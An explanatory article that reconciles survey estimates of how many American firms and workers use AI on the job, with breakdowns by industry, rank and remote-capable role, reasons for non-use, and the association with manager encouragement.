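The same economy, with the same firms using AI, can therefore produce a headline figure of 17% or 48%, and neither is wrong. A software company can use the first to see how many of its potential customers have already started using AI, while the second is a better guide to how many employees could encounter AI at work.

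Weighting by staff doesn't fully explain the gap between 18% and 78%, though. If every firm with 50 or more employees used AI and the BTOS total stayed at 18%, about 14% of smaller firms would also have to use it. If use didn't vary with size among those smaller firms, the firms using AI would employ about 77% of workers. Firm size alone could therefore explain the gap only if practically every larger employer used AI, and the BTOS finds that far fewer do. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, 69.4% of firms use AI even when each firm counts once, without weighting by staff. Its sample contains far more large firms than the BTOS (only 38% of its respondents have fewer than 50 employees, against 90%), but some of the gap must come from differences in the questions.

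The questions also differ. The Atlanta Fed asked executives about seven kinds of technology, including text generation, robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning. An executive whose factory had an automated welding line could answer yes even if no one there had used a chatbot. The share of the workforce in firms that used the technology fell to 54% when the survey counted only large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The BTOS has one general question about the past two weeks, which until the fall of 2025 covered only AI used "in producing goods or services".

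*Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, reports that the share of firms using AI went from about 10% to 17% almost at once when the Census Bureau widened its survey question in November 2025 to cover any business function. The share jumped because firms could now report using AI for marketing or accounting, not because they had suddenly rushed to adopt it. The article suggests that the new question may still miss some use. The main European survey asks firms about eight specific AI technologies. If narrow and broad use were related in the United States as they are in Europe, about 34% of American firms would have used AI in early 2025, twice the share the new question found at the end of the year. That projection is a stretch, but it supports the idea that firms remember more of their AI use when given a list.

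Allen adds some smaller reasons. About one in ten BTOS respondents doesn't know whether their firm uses AI. Others may leave out minor or experimental use because the survey used to ask about more substantial use. Executives may feel some pressure to say their firms use AI because investors and boards now expect it, which would raise the Atlanta Fed's figure. Allen has no measurements of this pressure's effect and says it needs more research.

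None of these figures measures how many people in a firm use AI. If one marketing manager at a company of 5,000 uses a chatbot, the company counts as using AI, and all 5,000 employees are included in the 78%. Even the executives who answered the Atlanta Fed's survey were mostly light users. Their most common answer, given by 35%, was that they used AI for up to an hour a week. Allen treats the 78% as an upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI tools on the job, and prefers the RPS for estimating how many use generative AI. Gallup's 12%, like the RPS estimate, is based on workers' answers about themselves.

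Gallup's figure for organizational adoption is more comparable to the employer surveys. In fall 2025, 38% of employees said their organization had integrated AI tools. That share would rise to 59% if all the employees who didn't know worked for organizations that had. The Atlanta Fed's 54% for large language models falls within that range, but its 78% for AI of any kind is well above it. This suggests that employees asked about "AI tools" think of chatbots and similar software rather than warehouse robots.

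## Which industries and jobs use AI most?

Technology employees use AI at work the most. In Gallup's fall 2025 survey, 31% of them used it every day, compared with 12% of all employees. Finance, higher education and professional services also ranked high, while retail had the smallest share of employees who used AI at all.

The table lists the ten industries that Gallup tracks, in order of total use, with dashes for missing figures. In the January report, Kemp gave all three measures only for technology, professional services and retail. The 40% for finance comes from Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, and the frequent and daily figures for health care come from Becker's Hospital Review. The two 8% figures come from Tom Jones's article on the news site Sherwood, *12% of American workers use artificial intelligence in their roles every day*.

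| Industry | Total users | Frequent users | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 77% | 57% | 31% |
| Finance | 64% | 40% | – |
| Colleges and universities | 63% | – | – |
| Professional services | 62% | 36% | 16% |
| K-12 schools | 56% | – | – |
| Community or social services | 41–43% | – | 8% |
| Government or public policy | 41–43% | – | 8% |
| Manufacturing | 41–43% | – | – |
| Health care | 41% | 25% | 13% |
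| Retail | 33% | 19% | 10% |
| All employees | 46% | 26% | 12% |

Technology, finance and professional services also led in frequent use in August 2025, at 50%, 33% and 30% respectively, according to Axios' *The jobs where people are using AI the most* (2025).

Even in technology, about seven in ten employees did not use AI daily, and most daily users work in other industries. Technology would have to employ about 19% of the workforce to account for half of all daily users (6 of the 12 in every 100 employees), and it employs far less than that.

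### Last in total use, but not in daily use

Retail has the lowest total use, eight to ten percentage points below government and community services, but its daily use is slightly higher than theirs, at 10% compared with 8%. Health care's total use is five points below the figure for all employees, but its daily use is one point above. Kemp grouped health care with retail and manufacturing as industries where use is low, which is true of total use but not of daily use.

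The order changes because some industries have few AI users who use it often, while others have many who use it occasionally. Daily users make up 40% of all users in technology, 32% in health care, 30% in retail and 26% in professional services, but only about 19% in government.

One possible reason is how often the same need comes up. Gene Walinski, the Home Depot associate who consults an AI assistant about once an hour, can use it whenever a customer asks something he can't answer. A government analyst might want help only with a monthly report. Makridis's comparison of the two sectors fits this idea. In the public sector, 21% of employees used AI frequently and 22% occasionally, compared with 25% and 16% in the private sector.

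Those sector figures add up to total use of 43% in the public sector and 41% in the private sector, both below the 46% for all employees. If all three figures came from the same sample, a small third group, such as nonprofits, would need implausibly high use to raise the average to 46%. Makridis probably used a somewhat different sample for the sectors, so it is safer to compare the sector figures only with each other.

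Retail's two-point lead over government in daily use could also be due to chance. If each industry had 1,000 respondents and the same design effect as the whole survey, the margin of error would be nearly four points for the difference in daily use and about six points for the difference in total use. Only the gap in total use is larger than its margin of error, so retail employees were clearly less likely than government employees to have used AI at all, but about as likely to use it every day.

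### The same industries in other surveys

The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) has almost the same figures as Gallup for the leading industries. Allen reports that 63% of finance workers and 62% of professional services workers in the RPS used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, compared with Gallup's 64% and 62% for AI of any kind. In manufacturing, the RPS figure had risen by 14.5 points, or about 58%, in a year. That implies a rise from 25% to nearly 40%, close to Gallup's 41–43%.

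The RPS surveys only a few thousand workers across all industries, so agreement within a point or two is partly luck. Industry definitions also differ. Allen's professional services category includes computer services firms along with lawyers, accountants and engineers, whereas Gallup has a separate technology category, so the two figures of 62% probably describe rather different groups of people. Allen adds that drug companies count as manufacturers and life sciences research firms as professional services, which may make health care look further behind than it is.

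Allen also compares five large industries in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which counts firms. Of the five, professional services had the highest share of firms using AI, at about 33%, followed by finance at about 30%. Allen reports that the Bureau's wider question raised manufacturing's share by 7.5 points, or 159%, which implies a rise from under 5% of firms to about 12%. Professional services firms were therefore nearly three times as likely as manufacturers to use AI, whereas in the surveys of workers the ratio was only about one and a half.

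Office workers at manufacturing companies could account for much of that difference. A carmaker employs thousands of engineers, buyers and accountants who can use a chatbot, but the BTOS gives it no more weight than a machine shop with six employees. The figure for manufacturing more than doubled when the Bureau began asking about all business functions, which suggests that many manufacturers use AI mainly away from the production line.

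### Jobs that people could do from home

Gallup also divides employees by whether they have a remote-capable role, meaning a job they say they could reasonably do remotely, even if they now work on site. In the fall survey, 66% of employees in remote-capable roles were total users, 40% were frequent users and 19% were daily users. In other roles, the shares were 32%, 17% and 7%.

Kemp describes remote-capable roles as typically desk and office jobs, so the difference in AI use probably comes from the kind of work people do, not from being at home. Gallup found a similar pattern in mid-2025, when 27% of white-collar employees used AI frequently, compared with 19% of all employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workplace Artificial Intelligence Use Has Doubled in Two Years* (2025).

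Kemp does not say how many employees hold remote-capable roles, but the figures for total use imply an answer. If *p* is their share of the workforce, the two groups have to average out to the 46% for everyone:

66*p* + 32(1 − *p*) = 46

*p* = (46 − 32) ÷ (66 − 32) = 0.41

About 41% of employees hold remote-capable roles, based on the figures for total AI use. The same calculation gives 39% from frequent use and 42% from daily use. The total-use estimate is the most reliable because rounding could move it only between 38% and 44%, while the daily-use estimate could be anywhere from 33% to 50%.

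Among 100 employees, the daily users then divide as follows:

Remote-capable roles: 41 × 19% = 7.8 daily users

Other roles: 59 × 7% = 4.1 daily users

People in remote-capable roles make up about two-thirds of daily users (7.8 of the 11.9 in every 100 employees). The other third, including Walinski, have jobs they must do in person. By the same method, in-person jobs account for about three-quarters of the employees who rarely or never use AI (40 of the 54 in every 100).

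### Leaders, managers and everyone else

AI use also rises with rank. In the fall survey, 69% of leaders, 55% of managers and 40% of individual contributors (employees who manage no one) were total users. Gallup's "leaders" appear to be senior managers, since Bloomberg Government described the group that used AI most often in mid-2025 as "managers of managers".

Frequent use has grown in all three groups. The 2026 figures are from Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*.

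| Frequent users | Second quarter 2023 | Fall 2025 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 17% | 44% | 51% |
| Managers | 15% | 30% | 36% |
| Individual contributors | 9% | 23% | 26% |

Kemp wrote in January that the gap in AI use between leaders and other employees had widened. Between leaders and individual contributors, it grew from 8 percentage points in 2023 to 21 in the fall of 2025, and then to 25. Leaders were about twice as likely as individual contributors to use AI frequently in 2023 and still are, so use has grown at about the same relative pace in both groups. The gap in points grew because leaders started from a higher level.

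Kemp suggested that leaders use AI more than individual contributors partly because they more often have office-based, remote-capable roles. A rough calculation suggests these roles don't explain the whole 29-point gap in total use. Total use is 34 points higher in remote-capable roles than in others, so the roles would have to be 85 points more common among leaders (29 ÷ 34) to account for the full gap. Even if every leader had one, only 15% of individual contributors could. That is unlikely, because 41% of all employees have such roles and most employees don't manage anyone.

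A more realistic guess is that 80% of leaders and 35% of individual contributors have remote-capable roles. That difference would produce a gap of about 15 points, roughly half the real one. The 80% and 35% are invented, but they show that the part of the gap Kemp attributes to roles could be large. Roles are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because leaders use AI more than the average person in a remote-capable role (69% against 66% in total use, and 44% against 40% in frequent use).

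Whether a job can be done remotely is a crude measure of job type, however. A call center agent and a head of strategy may both be able to work from home, but the head of strategy probably spends more of the day writing and planning. A more detailed measure might well explain more of the gap.

Leaders may also have better access to AI tools. In February 2026, Gallup compared ranks at organizations that provide AI tools to employees. Kemp reported that 67% of leaders used AI frequently, compared with 52% of managers, 50% of project managers and 46% of individual contributors. The gap between leaders and individual contributors was again 21 points, but leaders were only about one and a half times as likely to use AI frequently, instead of twice as likely. Unequal access may therefore explain some of their lead. Kemp concluded that role does not fully explain who uses AI, and pointed to manager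 support and how well the tools fit existing work. Leaders may also overstate their use because others expect them to use AI, a pressure Allen suspects executives feel.

### How well do a job's tasks predict AI use?

Industry, rank and remote capability only indirectly measure what people do at work. Bick, Blandin, Deming and Tyler Schumacher measured it more directly in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a working paper published by Equitable Growth. They used four rounds of the RPS, from August 2025 to May 2026, with about 13,900 workers. Each worker named their occupation and saw a list of its ten most important tasks, taken from O*NET, a government database of what jobs involve. The workers ticked the tasks they did, 4.7 on average, and then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI.

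Use was highest among computer and information research scientists (87%), followed by computer programmers (81%) and public relations specialists (80%). Animal caretakers (5%), receptionists (8%) and licensed practical nurses (10%) were at the low end. Among people whose job included reading documents for technical information, 61% used generative AI for that task. None of those who drove trucks or collected specimens from patients used it for those tasks.

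AI use can differ widely between occupations in the same industry, so an industry average may not describe many of its workers. In health care, only 17% of medical secretaries used generative AI. But Becker's cites a survey by Wolters Kluwer Health, a company that sells information to hospitals, in which 46% of nurses used it.

Several research groups have tried to predict where AI will be used by scoring jobs' "exposure" to it. Eloundou and colleagues, for example, judged whether a language model could at least double a worker's productivity in each task, then calculated the share of such tasks in each occupation. Bick and his co-authors compared six exposure scores with actual use. The best, by Felten and colleagues, accounted for 53% of the variation in use between occupations, while the worst, from 2018, before the current chatbots, accounted for less than 1%. For individual tasks, the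 three available scores accounted for between 7% and 44% of the variation.

The largest errors include overestimates for clerical workers and an underestimate for chief executives. Based on one of the Eloundou scores, 54% of receptionists were expected to use generative AI, but only 8% did. Among bank tellers, 18% used it instead of the predicted 52%, and among customer service representatives, 30% did instead of 61%. Bick and his co-authors suggest that confidential data, compliance rules and limited technical skills hold back clerical workers. Among chief executives, 80% used it instead of the predicted 52%, which the economists link to executives' freedom to decide how they work. If they are right, that freedom would also help explain why the leaders in Gallup's survey use AI more than their type of job would predict.

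Some of the other surprises may be due to sampling error. In the paper, 61% of construction equipment operators and 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used generative AI for their jobs. The economists included occupations with as few as 20 respondents, for which the margin of error can exceed 20 points, and the occupations with the largest prediction errors will tend to be those whose samples were, by chance, the least representative. Prediction errors in the same direction across several clerical occupations are better evidence than an error in any single occupation.

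### Different people, same work

Detailed occupation accounts for only about 18% of the variation in whether workers use generative AI. For a yes-or-no outcome like this, the percentage can be low even when rates of use differ widely between occupations. Suppose half of all workers were in occupations where 64% used AI and the other half in occupations where 22% did. Use would be nearly three times as common in the first group, but occupation would account for only about 18% of the variation because each group would contain many users and many non-users.

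Most occupations include many workers who use generative AI and many who don't. Bick and his co-authors describe current use as "widespread but shallow". In over 80% of occupations, more than a fifth of workers used it, but more than 70% used it in only about 15% of occupations. Use did not reach 70% for any task.

The paper also measures how much AI use depends on the person. The task alone accounted for 11% of the variation in whether someone used generative AI for it. Adding the person's age, sex, race and education raised this only to 13%, but adding who the individual was raised it to 44%. Some people use AI for much of their work, while others with the same tasks don't use it at all.

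The economists think one reason is that people who have learned to use AI for one task may find it easier to use for the next. Among current users, those who were already using generative AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. But early users may simply be keener on technology, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from learning.

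To get around that problem, the economists compared workers who did the same task but differed in how commonly people use AI for their other tasks. Suppose two employees in the same broad occupation both prepare budgets, but one also analyzes data and the other also arranges deliveries. If the habit of using AI spreads from one task to another, the first should be more likely to use it for the budget. The economists found that when AI use for a worker's other tasks was 10 points higher because of what those tasks were, use for the shared task was 5 to 7 points higher. Workers whose tasks led them to use AI on the job were also more likely to use it at home.

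This method assumes that people who like AI don't choose jobs with more tasks suited to it. The economists could compare workers only within broad occupational groups, because people in the same detailed occupation have tasks too similar for the test to work well. Within such broad groups, people who like AI could easily end up in different jobs from everyone else. The learning explanation is plausible, and three separate tests support it, but none of them rules out the possibility that these people chose jobs better suited to AI.

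### The gaps in 2026

By August 2026, daily AI use had reached 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, according to Gallup. In the other seven industries it ranged from 8% to 17%. Nine months earlier, in the fall of 2025, the lowest available figure was also 8%. Technology had gained 13 points since then.

A gap between two groups can grow in percentage points while shrinking as a ratio. If use rises from 10% to 20% in one group and from 20% to 35% in another, the gap grows from 10 points to 15, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.75. The table gives both measures for the industries and types of job with figures at two dates. Finance is missing because it has no daily-use figure for the fall.

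| Groups compared | Earlier | Later | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and professional services, daily use, fall 2025 to August 2026 | 31% and 16% | 44% and 24% | 15 to 20 | 1.9 to 1.8 |
| Technology and all employees, daily use, same dates | 31% and 12% | 44% and 16% | 19 to 28 | 2.6 to 2.8 |
| Technology and the lowest industry, daily use, same dates | 31% and 8% | 44% and 8% | 23 to 36 | 3.9 to 5.5 |
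| Remote-capable and other roles, frequent use, 2023 to fall 2025 | 13% and 8% | 40% and 17% | 5 to 23 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| Leaders and individual contributors, frequent use, 2023 to second quarter 2026 | 17% and 9% | 51% and 26% | 8 to 25 | 1.9 to 2.0 |
| Managers and individual contributors, frequent use, same dates | 15% and 9% | 36% and 26% | 6 to 10 | 1.7 to 1.4 |

Every gap in AI use widened in percentage points. Two narrowed as ratios: the gap between managers and individual contributors, and the gap between technology and professional services. Rounding could explain the second, so professional services may only have kept pace with technology. The ratio grew most between technology and the industry with the lowest use, and between remote-capable and other roles, so the groups that used AI least have fallen further behind on both measures.

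## Why did half of American workers never use AI at work?

In 2025 Gallup asked employees who did not use AI in their role for their main reason, and the most common answer, given by 44%, was that they did not believe AI could help with their work. Kemp's *Manager Support Drives Employee AI Adoption* reports that only 16% cited a lack of access to AI tools at their organization. Another 11% did not want to change how they did their job, 10% did not know how to use AI, 8% felt unsafe using it and 10% had some other reason.

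If those proportions still held that fall, when 49% of employees never used AI, about 22 of every 100 employees avoided it mainly because they saw no use for it, about eight because they had no access, and about four because they felt unsafe using it. The last reason was the closest on the list to an objection. The list had no separate entry for ethical opposition, which Gallup found was common when it asked about it in February 2026.

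These reasons are hard to separate. An accounts clerk whose company has never offered AI has had little chance to learn what it could do with an invoice, so she may well answer that it can't help her. The 16% therefore probably understates how much depends on employers.

### How many employers had adopted AI

In fall 2025, 41% of employees said their organization had not integrated AI tools, and another 21% did not know. But only 8% of employees gave lack of access as their main reason for not using AI. Most of those who knew of no AI tools from their employer therefore either used AI anyway or had a different main reason for not using it.

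Gallup changed this question in the third quarter of 2025, so its results from before and after do not form one series.

| Survey | Organization has integrated AI | Has not | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 33% | 67% | Not offered |
| May 2025 | 44% | 56% | Not offered |
| August 2025 | 37% | 40% | 23% |
| Fall 2025 | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| February 2026 | 41% | – | About 20% |
| May 2026 | 47% | – | About 20% |
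| August 2026 | 49% | – | – |

Until May 2025, employees asked whether their organization had adopted AI could answer only yes or no, which, as Kemp put it, "effectively encouraged respondents to make their best guess". In August they could also say they didn't know. On a single chart, organizational adoption would therefore appear to fall by seven percentage points that summer, while employees' own use rose from 40% to 45%. If nothing else changed that summer, 7 of the 23 percentage points for "don't know" came from people who would have guessed yes and 16 from people who would have guessed no.

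Growth can therefore be measured before or after the break, but not across it. Adoption rose at about the same pace in both periods, by 11 points in the year to May 2025 and by 12 points in the year to August 2026. Half of the second increase came between February and May 2026, when adoption rose from 41% to 47%.

In *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, Kemp argues that employers really did adopt more AI that spring. If employees had merely been learning about tools their organization already had, the share who didn't know whether it had adopted AI should have shrunk, but it stayed at one in five. The argument is reasonable, but some people who answered "no" in February may have been wrong and found out by May. They would have moved straight from "no" to "yes" without changing the share who didn't know.

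Employees in less senior roles are less likely to know whether their organization has adopted AI. In August 2025, 26% of individual contributors did not know, compared with 16% of managers and 7% of leaders. In an older Gallup comparison, 93% of chief human resources officers said their organization had begun using AI, but only 33% of employees had heard of their organization doing so. The two groups did not necessarily work for the same organizations, and "begun" could mean a trial in one department, but employees are clearly unaware of some adoption.

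The latest figure, 49%, is a share of employees, but Gallup mistakenly writes at one point that "49% of U.S. organizations" have begun integrating AI.

### Using AI when the employer hasn't adopted it

Anyone with a phone can open a free chatbot, whatever their employer has decided about AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Gene Walinski, the Home Depot associate who does this about once an hour, told the AP that his job would suffer without it because customers don't want to hear "I don't know". Workers also encounter AI in ordinary software, such as in the summaries Google puts above search results.

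About 46% of employees used AI at work, but only 38% reported in fall 2025 that their employer had adopted it. So at least 8% of employees used AI even though their employer hadn't adopted it or they didn't know that it had. The actual share was higher, because many people whose employer provides AI don't use it.

By a rough estimate, about 20 of every 100 employees in February 2026 worked at organizations with AI tools and used AI frequently, meaning at least a few times a week. Those organizations employed 41% of workers, and about half of their employees were frequent users, judging by Kemp's figures for each rank (46% of individual contributors, 67% of leaders). Since 28 of every 100 employees used AI frequently, the remaining eight or so did so at organizations that, to their knowledge, had not adopted it.

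*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, from a survey that asked separately about tools and encouragement. It covered about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries, including the United States, in January and February 2026. Among employees whose employer encouraged them to use AI but gave them no tools or training, 47% used generative AI for their job. Among employees who got no encouragement, tools or training, 10% used it, and 44% of American employees were in this last group.

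The lack of a company license explains only part of why workers don't use AI. Working for an employer that provides nothing and never mentions AI seems to matter a good deal more.

### Non-users who have access

In February 2026 Gallup looked at people who didn't use AI at work even though their organization made AI tools available. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace: What Separates Adopters and Holdouts* compares them with infrequent users at organizations that also provided the tools. Infrequent users use AI a few times a month or a few times a year. The last two figures come from *‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026), the AP's story on the same survey.

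| Reason | Non-users with access | Infrequent users with access |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Concerned about data privacy, security and compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Don't believe AI can assist with their work | 39% | 22% |
| Have used AI at work and didn't find it helpful | About 25% | – |
| Don't feel prepared to use AI effectively | About 20% | – |

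The percentages for non-users add up to more than 200, so people could give several reasons and gave about two each on average. They cover only the minority of non-users whose employers made AI available. Of every 100 employees, 41 worked at these organizations, and about half of those used AI frequently. The remaining 20 or so included infrequent users as well as non-users. Since about 50 of every 100 workers overall were non-users, fewer than two in five non-users had this access.

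In *Why your employees aren't using AI*, Semafor reporter Rachyl Jones (2026) left out that restriction and wrote that nearly half of workers who don't use AI have ethical objections or concerns about privacy and security. Gallup found 43% for each reason, so the share who gave at least one could be anything from 43%, if the same people gave both, to 86%, if no one gave both.

Privacy worries are almost as common among infrequent users as among non-users, so they do little to explain why some people use AI occasionally and others never do. The two groups differ much more on ethics (18 points) and usefulness (17 points). Kemp concludes that these are the most significant barriers to starting. That may be right, but people also find reasons for what they already do, and someone who has never needed AI gives up nothing by opposing it. A quarter of infrequent users use AI despite saying they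 are ethically opposed to it.

"Ethically opposed" is also broad, and Kemp doesn't break it down by reason. It could cover a designer who thinks AI companies stole other people's drawings, a nurse who thinks patients deserve a human answer, and someone who worries about how much electricity AI uses.

Ethical opposition is hard to find in the 2025 results, where "felt unsafe" and "some other reason" together came to 18%. Many people may have an ethical objection but avoid AI mainly for a more practical reason. Another possible explanation is that the results cover different groups of non-users. Non-users whose employer provides AI have chosen not to use a tool available to them, so one would expect objectors to be more common among them than among all non-users. If so, objectors will make up a growing share of non-users as more employers adopt AI, even if nobody changes their mind.

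The people O'Brien and Sanders interviewed for the April story were less opposed to AI than the phrase "AI resisters" in its headline suggests. Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland, uses AI every week for mundane tasks but makes her own PowerPoint slides, because it took her time to get good at them. Elizabeth Bloch, an employment lawyer in Louisiana, has ChatGPT help her write diplomatic letters when a case gets heated. When she tried AI for legal research, it made things up, even in tools built for lawyers. Scott Segal, a social worker in Virginia, regularly uses AI to find health care resources for his patients, though he expects it could soon replace him.

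Gallup would count all three as AI users. Pisone's reason for making her own slides matches the most common answer in the table, and Bloch's experience with research matches "didn't find it helpful", but each reason applies only to particular tasks. Gallup's question about frequency can't measure refusal to use AI for particular tasks, which is probably common among people who use it.

Many non-users later start using AI. Makridis followed the same workers from one survey to the next and found that 16% of those in his "never" group had become occasional users and 8% frequent users by the next survey they answered. Of all the pairs of answers he compared, 13.5% showed someone starting to use AI and 5.5% showed someone stopping. A quarter of the "never" group is a large share to change for supposed holdouts, although some of these changes will be people describing the same habits differently.

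### Does a manager's support make people use AI?

In Gallup's February 2026 survey of employees at organizations that have adopted AI, 78% of those who strongly agreed that their manager actively supports their team's use of it were frequent users, compared with 44% of the rest. On its web page about AI, Gallup calls manager support "the strongest driver of widespread adoption".

Calling manager support a "driver" of AI use goes beyond what the data can show. Managers may support AI because their teams already use it and the results look good. Employees who use AI every day also have more chances to notice what their manager thinks of it than those who never use it. And the same person reports both their own AI use and their manager's support, so someone enthusiastic about AI may rate everything connected with it more highly, including the manager.

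Job type alone could produce much of the association. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the employees at these organizations have desk jobs, and that 70% of desk workers and 30% of the others use AI frequently. Suppose also that 60% of desk workers and 12% of the others have a strongly supportive manager, and that this support has no effect on AI use. Frequent use would still be 63% among employees with supportive managers and 43% among the rest, a ratio of 1.5.

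The association has also weakened, possibly because more people now use AI whether or not their manager encourages it. Kemp put the ratio at 2.1 in 2025, when 28% of employees at organizations adopting AI strongly agreed that their manager supported its use. By May 2026, 36% strongly agreed.

Other conditions show similar differences. In February, 72% of employees who strongly agreed that their organization supports experimenting with AI were frequent users, compared with 44% of the rest. For clear AI policies, the shares were 68% and 47%, and for AI that fits well with existing systems, they were 88% and 55%. If they covered all employees, the last two figures would put frequent use above 55% overall, yet only 46% of individual contributors, who make up most of the workforce, used AI frequently. Many non-users probably didn't answer the question about fit, in which case the comparison omits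 many of the people whose non-use it is meant to explain.

After adjusting for workers' characteristics, Makridis finds that employees who said their organization had a clear AI strategy were 27 points more likely to use AI frequently than those who didn't, with a margin of error of about two points. This estimate comes from comparing different people. Makridis also follows the same people over time, which would allow a stronger test, such as whether people use AI more after moving to an employer with a clear strategy, but he uses that method to study burnout and engagement instead.

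*Mind the Gap* best answers the objection about job types. Bick and colleagues adjusted for occupation, industry, firm size, age, education, sex and country, and encouragement from the employer was still the strongest predictor of whether someone used AI. Tools provided by the employer were the second strongest. Among workers with neither encouragement nor training, 21% of those with such tools used AI, compared with 10% of those without. Training made no difference once the economists accounted for encouragement and tools.

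The economists also tested whether well-run firms attract workers who seek out new technology. Workers at firms that reward good performance did use AI more. But that relationship disappeared after the economists accounted for encouragement, tools and training, which suggests that what firms do about AI matters more than how well they are run in general.

Reverse causation remains a problem. Workers' characteristics, jobs and firms accounted for 16% to 19% of the variation in who used AI within each country, and adding encouragement raised this to between 42% and 47%. Such a large increase from one yes-or-no question could mean that encouragement is extremely effective, or that people who use AI are more likely to remember being encouraged. The economists call their evidence "correlational, not causal". Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026), a summary of the paper for general readers, is less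 careful and says that management practices drove most of the gap in AI use between the United States and Europe.

A large company could test whether encouragement increases AI use by choosing at random which managers promote AI and then comparing AI use across teams. In most of the experiments that Bick and colleagues review, researchers instead gave some workers access to an AI tool and measured their output. Encouragement plausibly leads some people to try AI, but nobody knows how many. American workers get more encouragement than Europeans and are less likely to say they don't use AI because it isn't useful for their job. Bick and colleagues suggest that encouragement may work partly by showing people what AI is good for. If they are right, some of the 44% who saw no use for AI in 2025 might have used it if someone had shown them an example.

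Gallup has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells data and consulting to organizations that want their staff to use more AI, under the name "AI Readiness and Adoption solution". Its web page on AI and productivity presents the figures on manager support and ends by inviting readers to get in touch. Rachyl Jones reported that Gallup is also working with Microsoft, which sells AI tools to employers, on a survey about AI in more than 140 countries. Gallup benefits if managers turn out to be what matters, since a consultant can offer to train managers but can do little for a roofer whose work doesn't call for AI. Bick and colleagues sell no such service and found an even larger difference for encouragement, so there is little reason to doubt the association itself, but Gallup's interest is a reason to be wary of the word "driver", which implies causation.

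## What do workers use AI for, and what do they say it changes?

Press reports of the 12% also included figures on what workers use AI for. Those figures came from an earlier Gallup survey, in the second quarter of 2025, and cover only employees who already used AI at work. Kemp reported that 42% of those users used it to consolidate information, 41% to generate ideas and 36% to learn new things. O'Brien and Sanders rounded all three to "about 4 in 10" and attributed them to a separate survey.

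Only 40% of employees used AI at work at that time, so the shares of the whole workforce are much smaller. About 17% of all employees used AI to consolidate information, 16% to generate ideas and 14% to learn new things. Kemp found no meaningful change in these uses since the second quarter of 2024, when Gallup first asked about them, although daily use doubled over the same year.

Chatbots were the most common type of tool, used by 61% of AI users, according to eWeek's *Which Jobs Are Using AI the Most?*. Writing and editing tools came second at 36%. The 36% doesn't measure how many users write with AI, because someone who has ChatGPT draft an email may think of it as a chatbot rather than a writing tool. Few people used AI to make predictions or operate complex equipment.

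### A store associate, a banker and a teacher

In the AP story, Walinski, the Home Depot associate, uses AI to look up supplies for customers. Tanzi, the investment banker, uses it to condense documents and also uses Bank of America's internal chatbot, Erica, for administrative tasks.

Joyce Hatzidakis, a 60-year-old high school art teacher in Riverside, California, uses AI to "clean up" her messages to parents. She writes a rough note, tells the chatbot what tone she wants, and has it revise the result if needed. She told O'Brien and Sanders that she now gets fewer complaints from parents. She also uses AI to help with recommendation letters, where she runs out of new ways to call a student creative. She began with ChatGPT and switched to Google's Gemini when her school district made it the official tool.

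Tanzi's work fits "consolidate information", the most common use in the 2025 survey, and Walinski's questions might count as learning new things. Hatzidakis's letters don't fit any of the three leading answers, although writing is one of the most common uses of AI.

Another interviewee, the Rev. Michael Bingham, a pastor in Jacksonville, Florida, asked a chatbot about the medieval theologian Anselm of Canterbury and got "gibberish". He says he would never ask a machine to help write his sermons.

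### The 2026 list of uses

Gallup published a different list in 2026, with writing and editing at the top. The table shows that list alongside the share of people in each row who said AI had a somewhat or extremely positive effect on their productivity. Kemp reported both sets of percentages for the second quarter of 2026. The middle column is calculated from the 52% of employees who used AI at the time.

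| Use of AI | Share of AI users | Share of all employees | Positive effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 51% | 27% | 68% |
| Search or research | 49% | 25% | 65% |
| General assistance or problem-solving | 39% | 20% | – |
| Data science or analytics | 18% | 9% | 75% |
| Presentations or slide decks | 17% | 9% | 76% |
| Coding assistance | 16% | 8% | 77% |
| Automation | 16% | 8% | 77% |

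The survey categories changed between 2025 and 2026, so the results don't show that workers moved from consolidating information to writing. An analyst who asks a chatbot to summarize five reports was consolidating information in the first survey, but in the second she might choose research, writing or general assistance for the same work. The 36% who used writing tools in 2025 also can't be compared with the 51% who used AI for writing in 2026, because the first question was about software and the second was about tasks.

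The group of AI users also changed between the two surveys, growing from 40% to 52% of employees. That growth accounts for nearly a quarter of the 2026 group, and new users may well start with different tasks than people who have used AI for years.

The U.S. Census Bureau found a similar mix of uses among all workers in March 2026. The most common was searching for information or technical help (37%), followed by writing (32%), generating ideas (32%), interpreting, translating or summarizing information (31%) and administrative tasks (27%). The figures for search and writing are higher than Gallup's shares of all employees, perhaps because the Bureau counted anyone who had ever used AI for a task.

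Among workers with at least a bachelor's degree, 46% had used AI to interpret, translate or summarize information, compared with 16% of those with no more than a high school education. Men were more likely than women to have used it to search for information (42% vs. 31%). Among those who used AI for work, 30% of men and 17% of women had used it every day in the previous week.

### What frequent users do differently

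Every use of AI that Kemp lists is more common among frequent users than infrequent users. Some of the largest gaps in percentage points are in common uses, such as writing, general problem-solving and managing email, but the largest ratios between the two groups are in specialized uses. In the second quarter of 2026, 22% of frequent users and 8% of infrequent users used AI for help with coding, 21% and 8% used it for automation, and 21% and 9% used it to manage tasks, schedules or projects.

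Kemp suggests that frequent users apply AI to more specific functions of their jobs. The jobs may explain much of this. A programmer can use a coding assistant all day, while a store manager may need AI only for the monthly staff newsletter. The programmer would then use AI frequently because of the job, not because of any particular skill with AI.

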